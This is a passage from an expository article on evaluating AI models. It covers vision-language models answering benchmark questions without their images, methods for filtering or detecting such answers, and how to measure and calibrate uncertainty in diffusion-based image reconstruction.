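Each of the four models had an average mirage score between 70 and 80% across six benchmarks, without correction for chance. Averages by benchmark ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks toward the top. In Asadi and colleagues' counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 77.8% with them. The images added 39.9 points, which contradicts their statement that images always added less accuracy than the models achieved without them.

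The researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Instead, it learned from the training examples how the benchmark's questions are phrased and how its wrong options are chosen, which radiologists don't get to practice. The result is evidence against using ReXVQA scores to measure how well a model reads X-rays.

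Benchmark designers often look for such leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses some leaks. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image had been removed than when it was removed without notice. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions in 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five.

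They infer that the model has two modes and picks up on hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if an image were there. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because they tested one model with one wording, and the added instruction also asked the model to write out its reasons. Either way, a tester should remove the image without announcing it.

### Filtering out questions that need no image

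Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The tester first runs every model in a comparison on the whole benchmark without images, then removes each question that at least one model answered correctly. All the models are then scored with images on the remaining questions. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
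| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap ranks on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text had inflated the original rankings. But the new order depends on about five questions on the first benchmark and about ten on the second, so it could easily be chance.

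The filter also removes many good questions. Suppose a benchmark has five options per question and the text contains no clues to the answers. Three models that guess independently will all miss a given question with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. B-Clean would therefore remove the other 49%, even though every question needs its image. It removed 74 to 77% of the questions from the two five-option benchmarks, so the text probably does contain clues to some answers, but lucky guesses could explain much of the removal.

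Ahmed and colleagues compared their five models' results with pure guessing. The B-Clean rule flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing would have flagged 69.9%. The observed figure can be lower because models sometimes decline to answer and often make the same mistakes. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones. That figure is better evidence of leakage than any of the multiple-choice figures because a lucky guess is much less likely on these questions.

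B-Clean has the opposite problem with questions whose text is misleading. For example, a case description may suggest a common disease while the image shows a rare one. If all three models choose the common disease without the image, they get it wrong and the question stays. The filtered benchmark therefore collects questions whose text points to a wrong answer. A model that relies on the text even when it has the image can then score worse than random guessing, and any of the three models would score zero if it ignored the images and repeated the answers it gave without them.

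This may be why GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which has five options. It got 37 of the 240 remaining questions right, where guessing would average 48. A guesser would score that low about 4% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

A model that was not part of the filtering has an unfair advantage, because the remaining questions still include those that it can answer from the text and the other models cannot. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing such a model with the original candidates. Adding it properly requires filtering the questions again, which changes every model's score.

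A simpler approach is to keep all the questions and report accuracy with and without images. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, images raised accuracy by an average of 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM. The gain also depends on the model. Asadi and colleagues found that images raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM by 21.7 points.

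### Looking for mirages inside the model

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image when it had it. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. They used two open models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion).

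They first labeled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer with and without the image and the two responses were worded similarly, scoring above 0.7 on a measure that compares word counts. They labeled it non-mirage-like if the model said it needed an image when it had none. They left out cases where the model gave confident but different answers with and without the image.

To keep the topic from revealing the label, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rephrase each question four times. For some questions, the model described an absent image in response to one phrasing and asked for it in response to another. These questions provided pairs of examples with the same image and nearly the same wording but different labels.

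A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. Linear probes on the activations passed from layer to layer were right on 57 to 75% of these pairs, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right on 45 to 67%. It was less accurate than the probe in every comparison, though in one case by only about a percentage point.

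Another type of probe did much better, with up to 97.4% accuracy. It used the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the non-mirage label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and this probe's input included the activations from that run. It may simply have detected that the model was asking for the image.

The labels are also questionable. Suppose a model examines an X-ray and finds it normal, but would have guessed "normal" without the image. The two responses match, so the rule classifies the first as mirage-like even though the model used the image. The probes predict how the model behaves without the image, which isn't quite the same as whether it used the image when it was there.

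Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. With *textual bias*, the model ignores visual information and answers from the wording of the question. With a *spurious image*, it internally forms something like a false picture and answers from that. If they are right, cleaning up the text of benchmarks would help only with textual bias.

Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. The probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5 mini labeled 98% of the mirage-like examples as ones for which a person would need the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Compared with a bare "What is the answer?", the question's wording on average lowered the probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer on VQA-RAD and raised it on the other two. The researchers reason that since the wording doesn't help on VQA-RAD, the model must be relying on an imagined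 picture.

It could also be relying on a default answer without using any picture. Training separate probes on the questions that people could answer from the text and those they couldn't did not improve accuracy.

A causal test would help decide. While the model runs, the researchers would alter the activations that seem to represent the false picture, then check whether the false description disappears and answers about real images stay the same. They leave this for future work and describe the two kinds as a hypothesis.

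### Whether models use the images they do get

A model can invent an image when none is given and still read a real one correctly, so these results don't show that models ignore images. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming this.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, compared models' answers with and without pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each of 11 open models, they kept only the cases in which the model preferred the expected answer without an image. In 64 to 82% of those cases, adding the picture switched the model to the answer shown. When they used a plain gray image instead on three of the models, almost none of the switches happened, so the picture's content was responsible.

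Blurring the unexpected object weakened the preference for the correct answer, while turning an equally large area elsewhere in the picture gray had almost no effect. Vankadaru and DuTell found something similar in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When these models saw only the part of the picture with the object, they kept the picture's answer 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 30 to 51% when they saw only a random part of the same size.

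Still, the open models gave the expected answer in 18 to 36% of cases where the picture showed something else. To find these errors, a tester needs images that contradict what the text suggests, because removing images would not have revealed them.

Swapping the image can show whether a model's answer depends on it. Ahmed and colleagues asked each question with an all-black image, with a different image of the same kind and with an unrelated image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had the right image in 73.9% of cases with the black image, 37.5% with the image of the same kind and 23.7% with the unrelated one. The 37.5% figure may matter most to a hospital, because it covers cases where someone has mixed up two patients' X-rays.

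### Comparing answers while a system is running

The same comparison can serve as a safeguard in a working system. A controlling program sends the model the question with and without the image, then compares the responses. If the image made no difference, the program withholds the answer or asks for the image again. Asadi and colleagues describe a version for heart diagnosis that also rephrases the question and checks one type of input against another. They report that the system's individual models produced mirages at rates comparable to the leading models, but the complete system produced none, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

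A cruder test that compares only the answers could do harm by rejecting correct ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 chest X-rays are normal and that a model always answers "normal" when it has no image. A program that rejects every answer matching the no-image answer would reject all 90 correct reports of a normal chest. Comparing probabilities would work better. If the model gives "normal" a probability of 70% without the X-ray and 99% with it, the X-ray made a difference even though the answer is the same.

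Many models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a difference between one response with the image and one without it may be due to chance. The program needs several responses of each kind, which multiplies the computation, and it has to determine whether differently worded responses mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, requires the same comparison.

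Another option is to check the image before the model answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a detector that sorts images into those that relate to the question, those that don't, and those that are blank or contain only noise. Only the first group goes to the model. The paper also reports a "mirage rate", but defines it as the number of invalid inputs the detector lets through divided by the number of all inputs, valid ones included. Three quarters of the test inputs are invalid, so a system with no detector would score 75% however its model responded. Multiplying the reported rate by 4/3 gives the share of invalid inputs that get through, so a detector with a rate of 15% lets through 20% of them.

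## Drawing repeated samples to see what varies

The tests for mirages compare a model's answers with and without its input. With an image generator, a tester can also run the model repeatedly on the same input. When ChatGPT unmasked the same photograph of a senator 100 times, the face changed from run to run. Details that change between runs are ones the input did not determine for that model.

### Making a spread map

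Most image generators start from random noise, and a number called the *seed* determines which noise they start from. *Generative Spectrum Cartography* (2025), which reconstructs maps of radio signals, gives a simple recipe. Keep the measurements fixed, run the model M times with different seeds, and compute the average and the variance at each pixel. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation,

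s = √( Σ (xₘ − x̄)² / (M − 1) )

where xₘ is the pixel's brightness in sample m and x̄ is its average over all the samples. A picture of s at every pixel is a *spread map*.

If the two-pixel sensor gives a reading of 0.5 and a program learned from black-and-white edges, half of them with white on the right, about half the program's samples will be (0, 1) and half (1, 0). Their average is gray, and the standard deviation is about 0.5 at both pixels, the maximum for brightnesses between 0 and 1. If nine in ten of the edges had white on the right, the standard deviation would be 0.3.

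Vuong and colleagues mapped how much each pixel varied across five seeds in FixAnything, their system for cleaning up video renderings of 3D scenes. The variation was low on sky and ground, where the model continues the texture it receives, and high on things like buildings, where several completions are plausible. In scenes built from six photographs, the mean signal-to-noise ratio was 25.7 decibels for the quarter of pixels that varied least and 14.4 for the quarter that varied most. These ratios correspond to typical errors of about 5% and 19% of the brightness range.

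That is a useful difference for five runs and no extra training, though Vuong and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. Some of the gap may come from the subject matter, since a slightly wrong sky is still nearly the right blue, while a misplaced window puts glass where there should be brick. A tester can control for this by also comparing pixels of the same kind. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) does this for brain tumor outlines, correlating uncertainty with error over the whole image and separately along the tumor's predicted edge.

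Spread tends to increase with error in other fields too. *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.65 for image restoration. In *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026), which reconstructed walnuts from 20 X-ray views, spread explained 46.2% of the variance in the error, equivalent to a correlation of 0.68. *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 for maps of dark matter, but alongside a plot that averages the errors of points with similar spread, and such averaging hides much of the scatter.

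### Steering a diffusion model

The spread of the samples means little unless the model draws them in the right proportions. An exact posterior sampler returns each possible object with the probability that Bayes' rule gives it, based on the prior and the measurement. If white is on the right in 90% of the scenes that could have produced a reading, it is on the right in about 90% of the samples.

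Many current samplers use *diffusion models*. Developers add noise to images and train a network to estimate the clean originals. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, which pushes the picture toward images that are likely under the prior. To match a measurement, the program adds a second push toward images that would have produced it. In principle, the sum of the two pushes gives exact posterior samples.

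The second push is harder to calculate. Halfway through denoising, the picture is still mostly noise and could turn into many different clean images. The exact push depends on how well each of these images fits the measurement, so calculating it would require finishing the denoising many times at every step. A popular shortcut called diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) uses only the average of the possible clean images. It applies the forward model to that average, compares the result with the measurement and adjusts the noisy picture to reduce the mismatch. Other methods approximate the possible images with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the average.

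Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, examined the errors these shortcuts cause. They treated the prior as a finite list of examples, which makes the exact posterior for that list easy to compute at any noise level. They weighted each example by how well it explains the measurement, and the posterior is the weighted list blurred by the noise. The calculation becomes less accurate near the end of denoising, but before that it closely matched the true posterior in problems where they knew it.

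A prior with several separate peaks was enough to make the shortcuts fail, even when the instrument was linear, the true posterior had only one peak, and the samplers used the true prior instead of a learned one. If every two-pixel scene were either all black or all white, a reading near 0 would leave only black, but the bell-shaped methods would sometimes produce white. They overestimate how varied the possible clean images are, so some samples drift away from anything that fits the measurement, and the push toward realistic images then takes over. DPS got the spread wrong throughout the denoising. With nonlinear instruments, it also missed some possible answers and produced impossible ones. Adjusting the balance between its two pushes helped only in some cases.

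Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that such a sampler could turn the MRI measurements of a tumor into a tumor-free image, and that a person might not notice. Checking each sample against the measurements would often catch this, but it wouldn't correct how often each kind of image appears among the samples that do fit. The test problems were small enough to plot on a grid, so we can't infer from them how often these failures occur in full-size images.

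In *Beyond Accuracy*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested samplers on real images and on a toy problem with a known posterior. On the toy problem, the RED-Diff method had an average error of 1.11, slightly less than the 1.13 of exact posterior samples. But it scored 1.57 on a measure of how far samples departed from the posterior, compared with 0.35 for the exact samples. Methods with high scores on this measure had missed the weaker of two clusters of answers or bunched their samples too tightly.

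Their score doesn't require the true image, so they also used it on CT scans, running each method 50 times. With 20 X-ray views, DPS and RED-Diff were about equally accurate, at 31.5 and 31.3 decibels, but the score for DPS was 26 times as high. *PosteriorBench* (2026) likewise finds, on problems such as underground carbon storage, that a method can match the observations and still misrepresent the uncertainty.

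The score assumes the learned prior is correct, so it tests only the sampler. Qiu and colleagues write that scans from an unfamiliar dataset consistently raised the score, but in their results it fell slightly for two of the five methods.

### When every sample contains the same invention

Low spread does not prove that the input supports a detail, because all the samples come from one prior. A two-pixel program trained only on uniform gray surfaces returns (0.5, 0.5) on every run, so the spread is zero even though the sensor never measured the difference between the pixels. A face generator trained only on clean-shaven men would give the masked agent a bare chin every time, and the spread map would mark the chin as certain.

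Better sampling can't fix this. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026), a study of a method for imaging stars, explains that if the truth lies outside what the prior allows, the reconstruction will contain structure that is typical of the prior but not required by the data. For shapes of a kind missing from the prior, the signal-to-noise ratio had to be several times higher before the data overrode the prior. Iagaru and colleagues warn that in such cases hallucinations may pass as high-confidence features.

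The samples usually share a forward model too. *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout* (2026), on measurements of hot plasma in a fusion reactor, notes that its samples differ only in their random noise, so their spread doesn't reflect errors in the prior or the forward model. Ranges that should have contained the reference value at 95% of pixels did so at only 43 to 48%.

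High spread between samples can also mislead. *ARCO* (2026), a paper on eye scans, notes that the spread may reflect noise from the original scanner that the model has learned to imitate. In that case, the grain changes from sample to sample while the anatomy stays the same.

*When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) tests a prior by altering it to different degrees and computing how strongly the measurement supports each one. Strong support for a large alteration suggests that the original prior is wrong, though not necessarily in the way the tester altered it. The test works only if the alteration changes what the instrument would record. For example, a two-pixel prior that mostly puts white on the right predicts the same readings as one that mostly puts it on the left, so no reading can support one over the other.

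### Training several models

Another partial remedy is to train several models separately and see where they disagree. *Parameter Inference and Uncertainty Quantification with Diffusion Models* (2026) credits these *deep ensembles* to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who described them in 2017. Dropout sampling, from about the same time, takes less compute because it uses only one network. It switches off a random part of the network on each run, so the runs act like slightly different models.

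Samples from an ensemble of generators vary both within each model and between models. A tester can separate the two kinds of variation by running each model with many seeds, whereas running each only once would mix them. Suppose one program puts white on the right in 90% of its samples and another, trained on different scenes, does so in 50%. The variance of the right pixel is 0.09 within the first program's samples and 0.25 within the second's, or 0.17 on average. The programs' average brightnesses, 0.9 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.04. Adding 0.17 and 0.04 gives 0.21, the variance of all the samples combined. With enough scenes from the same place, the programs' averages would converge and the 0.04 would shrink toward zero. The variation within each program would remain unless nearly all the edges there faced the same way.

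*IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026) applied an ensemble of five diffusion models to ultrasound images. The models disagreed more on images where the error was larger, as a tester would hope. According to the paper, if the error is large but the models agree, they are making a systematic mistake.

A tester can see such a mismatch only when the true image is available. For a new patient's scan it isn't, so agreement between the models doesn't show whether they are right. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) explains that the models can fail together on unfamiliar images because they learn from the same training data. For example, five models trained on adult brains may all make an infant's brain look adult.

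### Splitting the spread by its source

Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, divide up the spread of a single model when the instrument is linear. They split the object into α, the part the instrument records, and β, the part in the null space. For the two-pixel sensor, α is the average brightness and β is the difference between the pixels. The measurement y tells us about β only through α, so

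Var(β | y) = E[Var(β | α)] + Var(E[β | α])

where E is an average, and the outer average and variance on the right run over the values of α that remain possible given y. The first term is the uncertainty about β that would remain if someone knew α exactly, so it is intrinsic ambiguity. The second is uncertainty that spreads to β because noise has left α uncertain.

If the sensor gives an exact reading of 0.5 and edges are equally common in both directions, the difference is +1 or −1. Its variance is 1, all from the first term, and a less noisy sensor would not reduce it. Now suppose that scenes with an average of 0.25 are always uniform and scenes with an average of 0.5 always have white on the right. If a noisy reading leaves the two averages equally likely, the difference is 0 or 1. Its variance is 0.25, all from the second term, and a cleaner reading would remove it.

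Guo and colleagues call the second term estimation uncertainty, but it covers noise and errors in inferring α, not a shortage of training data. Both terms depend on what the model has learned about β, so a bad prior can distort either. A tester therefore still needs an ensemble to see the effect of limited training.

| Where the variation appears | Likely source | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
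| Between samples, with the measured part known exactly | The instrument does not record this feature | A different kind of measurement, or more of the object measured |
| Between samples, only when the measured part is uncertain | Noise, or errors in handling it | A cleaner or repeated measurement, or better inference |
| Between separately trained models | Limited training | More training data of the right kind, or a better model |

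The researchers tried the split on knee MRI scans that kept a quarter of the data. As they added noise, the total rose and the first term stayed flat. The first term had to stay flat because they computed it from the noise-free α, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than the model. Needing the exact α also limits the method, because it is available only for test images with a known ground truth.

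Their test on brain activity is more informative. They simulated recordings from 60 sensors on the scalp and tried to recover activity at 4,699 points on the brain's surface, so nearly all of the answer lies in the null space. Two models for β, each paired with the same model for α, gave almost equally accurate reconstructions, with correlations of 0.698 and 0.693 with the truth, but they differed in ways that accuracy alone would not reveal. The diffusion model showed the most uncertainty in deep regions and along the midline, where scalp sensors are known to be weak. The variational autoencoder, an older type of generator, showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. A calibration test showed that the diffusion model's samples contained too much hidden activity and the variational autoencoder's too little.

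### When the forward model is uncertain

So far the tester has known what the instrument does, but someone sharpening a photograph may know only roughly how the camera moved. If the software treats one guess about the blur as exact, it will distort the picture in every sample to make up for the error in the guess.

Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, let the sampler allow for this. For each candidate image, their method calculates how the measurement would change if the blur were slightly different, and it penalizes mismatches of that kind less. With a single uncertain setting, the variance allowed for a measurement is

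σ² + J²τ²

where σ is the noise, τ is the uncertainty in the setting and J is how strongly the setting affects the measurement. If the two-pixel sensor multiplies the average brightness by a factor of 1 ± 0.1, a scene with an average of 0.5 gets an extra variance of 0.0025, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05. A black scene gets none, because the factor makes no difference to it.

They compared samplers with and without this change, using 12 seeds per case. When the width of a simple blur was uncertain, the squared error fell by 9 to 20%, depending on the sampler. For motion blur it fell by 51 to 92%, but the baseline was weak because the unmodified samplers treated the average blur as the exact blur of every photograph. A sampler called DAPS improved the most, from 17.68 to 28.84 decibels. The unmodified version reached 30.65 decibels when it was given the true blur.

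A simpler fix is to set the sampler's assumed noise level higher than the measurement's actual noise. For another sampler, PnP-DM, the best version of that fix reached 23.37 decibels on motion blur, compared with 26.64 for the full method. Samplers that already estimate the blur gain less, and for one of them, BlindDPS, individual reconstructions of motion-blurred photographs became slightly worse. In MRI, where the uncertainty was about the receiving coils, the gain was only 0.01 decibels. But a score that compares the whole set of samples with the truth improved in all 12 comparisons.

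The method needs a reasonable estimate of the instrument's uncertainty. It tolerated errors of about 20% in that estimate, but the researchers did not test it on a different population of camera movements. Each sample took up to three times as long in most of the configurations they timed, and 7.1 times as long for DAPS on motion blur.

### How many samples to draw

The experiments above used from 5 to 500 samples. The right number depends on what the tester wants to learn. The table gives the typical error in the estimated standard deviation, assuming the variation follows a bell curve, and the chance that no sample contains an alternative to which the model assigns some probability.

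| Samples | Typical error in the standard deviation | Chance of missing a 10% alternative | Chance of missing a 1% alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 35% | 59% | 95% |
| 12 | 21% | 28% | 89% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | 5% | Almost 0 | 13% |

Five samples are enough to show roughly where the model is unsure, but far too few to rule out a rare disease. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an alternative to which the model gives a 1% probability, and an alternative with zero probability will never appear.

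An accurate average image requires fewer samples. The average of M exact posterior samples has an expected squared error that is (1 + 1/M) times the minimum, so a single sample has twice the minimum error, and averaging eight brings the error within 12.5% of the minimum. In *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?*, accuracy rose from 26.9 decibels with one sample to 28.2 with four and 29.2 with eight.

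Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, pair every starting noise with its negative, which is equally likely. The two resulting images tend to deviate from the average in opposite directions, so averages are more precise for the same number of runs. When they estimated the average error of face reconstructions, ordinary sampling would have needed 34 to 84% more runs for the same precision. I wouldn't use this method for a spread map without testing it first, because if the second image were a perfect mirror of the first around the average, both would deviate by the same amount, and the second would add nothing to the estimate of the spread.

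### Pixels, regions and misplaced edges

A spread map treats every pixel separately, so it doesn't show how pixels vary together. In the two-pixel example, each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, so the ranges include (0, 0) and (1, 1), though neither fits a reading of 0.5. In 2023, *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems* showed the same effect in full images. Picking values at random from the pixel ranges gave noisy pictures that did not resemble plausible reconstructions, so the ranges exaggerated the uncertainty.

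A standard deviation map also exaggerates small shifts in edges. If the border between a black and a white area moves by one pixel from sample to sample, the pixels along it flip between 0 and 1 and can reach a standard deviation of 0.5, although every sample shows the same shape. A faint lesion that is only 0.1 brighter than its surroundings and appears in half the samples has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is a tenth as prominent on the map as the harmless border.

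*Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how much small shifts matter when comparing an uncertainty map with actual errors. The task was to align heart images, and a network predicted the uncertainty directly instead of drawing samples. The most uncertain fifth of pixels overlapped with the most wrong fifth by 51.1% on one dataset and 60.7% on another, against 20% expected by chance. Allowing a shift of one pixel raised the overlap to 69.1% and 76.0%. Some of that rise is automatic, because a looser match also increases the overlap expected by chance.

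When a decision depends on a particular structure, it is better to measure that structure in every sample. A radiologist could count how many samples contain the lesion and compare its size across them. Small shifts in the lesion's position don't affect these measurements, and the count makes it obvious if the lesion is missing from some samples. This method requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, so the pixel map is still useful for finding places that nobody thought to check.

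## Checking stated uncertainty against the truth

Suppose a model's repeated samples put a hidden value at 10, give or take 2. The samples alone can't show whether 2 is the right size, because they would look the same if the real errors were twice as large. To find out, a tester needs many cases with known answers, since a single miss may be bad luck. Testers usually get these cases by hiding part of each complete measurement and having the model fill it in.

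### Measures of calibration

The tester first picks a quantity to check, such as the brightness of a pixel, the average over a region or the size of a lesion. For one test case, let t be the true value, m the average of the samples and s their standard deviation. The *z-score* is

z = (t − m) / s

so if m is 10, s is 2 and the truth is 13, z is 1.5. Over many cases, a calibrated model's z-scores average about 0 and have a standard deviation, or *width*, of about 1. A width of 2 means that the errors are typically twice as large as the model states.

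The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is the share of samples at or below the truth. With 50 samples, the truth can take 51 positions, from below all of them to above all of them. If the model is right, the truth behaves like one more sample, so every position is equally likely and a histogram of the positions over many cases is flat. The truth should then fall below or above all 50 samples in only about 4% of cases. This rank test works even if the samples don't follow a bell curve.

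A *coverage curve* plots coverage against confidence level. For the 90% level, the tester takes the range that holds the middle 90% of the samples and counts how often the truth falls inside it. Repeating this for other levels gives the curve, which follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated.

*Sharpness* is the average standard deviation of the samples, so a lower number means narrower ranges. Calculating it doesn't require the true values, so a low number is no evidence that the ranges are right. But of two calibrated models, the one with narrower ranges is more useful.

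| Model | z-scores | Histogram of ranks | Coverage curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | Average 0, width 1 | Flat | On the diagonal |
| Overconfident | Width above 1 | Too many at both ends | Below the diagonal |
| Underconfident | Width below 1 | Too many in the middle | Above the diagonal |
| Right spread, but guesses too high | Average below 0 | Too many at the low end | Below the diagonal |

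With few samples per case, m and s are imprecise, which widens the z-scores and can make a perfect model look badly overconfident. If the values follow a bell curve, a perfect model's z-scores have an expected width of 1.03 with 50 samples per case, 1.15 with 12 and 1.55 with five.

A small test set can hide overconfidence. If a model's 95% ranges contain the truth only 87% of the time, they will still contain it in at least 19 of 20 test cases about a quarter of the time. Using many pixels from the same few images doesn't solve this, because neighboring pixels tend to be wrong together.

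### Filling a hole in a particle detector

Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, applied these measures to calorimeters, the parts of a particle detector that record energy. When some cells stop working, the image of a collision has a hole in it. Physicists may discard the affected data or estimate the missing energy from neighboring cells, but the estimate is a single value with no stated uncertainty.

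The researchers generated 1,000 images, each 24 by 64 cells, of collisions between gold nuclei and hid the same 8 by 8 block in every image. Four methods then filled in the block 50 times per image. All four used the same diffusion model and differed in how they made its output agree with the visible cells.

In the table, the z-scores are for the average energy of the block, and the spread is the average standard deviation of a single cell. The last column is calculated by assuming the z-scores follow a bell curve with their observed average and width.

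| Method | Average z-score | Width | Spread (sharpness) | Truths inside the 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDNM | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.497 | 94% |
| RePaint | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.495 | 93% |
| GGD | 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.496 | 89% |
| DDRM | −0.36 | 1.24 | 0.433 | 87% |

DDNM's width matches the width expected from a perfect sampler with 50 samples. DDNM also took about 66 seconds per image, compared with 663 for RePaint.

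DDRM had the narrowest spread, so anyone comparing only the widths of the ranges would have picked the worst-calibrated method. It put about 4% too much energy in the block on average, which made its average z-score negative. Its 95% ranges would miss the truth 13% of the time instead of 5%. The bias explains only a small part of the extra misses, since unbiased ranges of the same width would still miss about 11% of the time.

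The rank test and the coverage curve also showed that DDRM was overconfident. The cause was at least partly a setting that controls how much fresh noise DDRM adds at each step. At the default of 0.85, the rank histogram was mildly U-shaped. Raising the setting to 1 made the U shape much stronger, and lowering it made the histogram nearly flat. A tester who tunes a setting this way should check the result on new images, because the chosen value may suit the first set by chance.

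Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the methods. Raj and Esha fitted straight lines to the predicted and true block averages, and the slopes imply a correlation of about 0.79 for all four. Even a crude method that fills the hole with the average of the visible cells has a correlation of 0.78. That method gives a single value with no range, so its coverage was zero at every level.

### Spread that rises with error

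Calibration also differs from the correlation between spread and error, which researchers sometimes report as evidence of calibration. *Generative Diffusion Priors for 3D Mapping of the Dark Universe*, for example, reports its correlation of 0.92 under the heading "Uncertainty Calibration". But correlation ignores scale. Dividing all of a calibrated model's standard deviations by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, but the 95% ranges would then contain the truth only about 16% of the time.

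Conversely, a model that gives every pixel the same standard deviation can be calibrated on average with no such correlation. The correlation helps a user find where errors are likely to be larger, but the user needs calibration to know how large they are likely to be.

The score of 0.92 also doesn't distinguish the method from its competitor, an older method that trains an ensemble of networks. The older method scored 0.90, even though its samples lacked fine structure and smeared matter along the line of sight.

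The researchers' plot of the average absolute error for groups of points with similar stated standard deviations could also be used to check calibration. If the errors follow a bell curve, a calibrated model's average absolute error is about 0.8 times its stated standard deviation, so the groups should lie on a line with that slope. If the average absolute error equaled the stated standard deviation, the stated value would be about 20% too small.

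The paper also shows that its samples have the right amount of structure at each scale. It concludes that the ranges for quantities such as the number of density peaks should be correctly calibrated on real data. This doesn't follow, because a map drawn from an accurate prior without any measurements would also have the right amount of structure, but its peaks would be in the wrong places. A direct test would count the peaks in many simulated universes and check where each true count ranks among the counts from the samples for that universe.

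### Where the true images come from

In the calorimeter study, Raj and Esha deliberately drew the true images from the same diffusion model that the four methods used as their prior. If the truth is a draw from the prior, an exact sampler must pass every test, so any failure beyond chance comes from the sampler. This is called *simulation-based calibration*.

For the same reason, the test can't detect a wrong prior. The two-pixel program that learned mostly from edges with white on the right would pass on scenes generated from its own prior, no matter how wrong that prior is in places where most edges face the other way.

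Held-out data can reveal such errors. The diffusion model learned from about 600,000 simulated collisions of each type, so a tester could first try the methods on simulated collisions that the model had not seen. If the methods passed on generated images but failed on these collisions, the model would not have learned the simulation well enough.

The next step would be to take real collisions recorded while every cell worked, hide the readings from a block of cells, and treat those readings as the truth. A failure only at this step would suggest that the simulation differs from the real detector, in which case improving the sampler would not help. A hospital could run a similar test by discarding part of the data from full MRI scans to imitate fast scans.

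*The information content of optical intensity interferometry* gives an example of an error that only independent test images can expose. Besides stars, the researchers reconstructed the disks of gas around black holes. Their prior came from a formula that always leaves a dark hole in the middle of the disk. They tested it on three images from a separate physical simulation, and in one, gas in front of the disk hid the hole completely.

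The samples for that image correctly showed a diffuse glow instead of a disk, but they all had a small dark point in the center that the true image lacked. Because the point was the same in every sample, the spread map did not reveal this error. Overall accuracy did not reveal it either, as the samples' correlations with the true images were between 0.90 and 0.99. If the test images had come from the formula, they would all have had the dark center, and the samples would have looked correct.

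Testers can also make test images that the prior would never produce. The same researchers replaced the spots on a star with a tic-tac-toe board. The prior had learned compact spots, so with moderately noisy data the average reconstruction put a dark spot inside the Os, where the true image had a hole. With less noise, the holes reappeared. Such tests show the false details the model tends to add, though not how often it will be wrong in practice.

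### When the average hides the error

Even with real test images, a model can have the right coverage without using its input well. A program that ignores the input and samples from an accurate prior also has the right coverage, just as a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain is calibrated.

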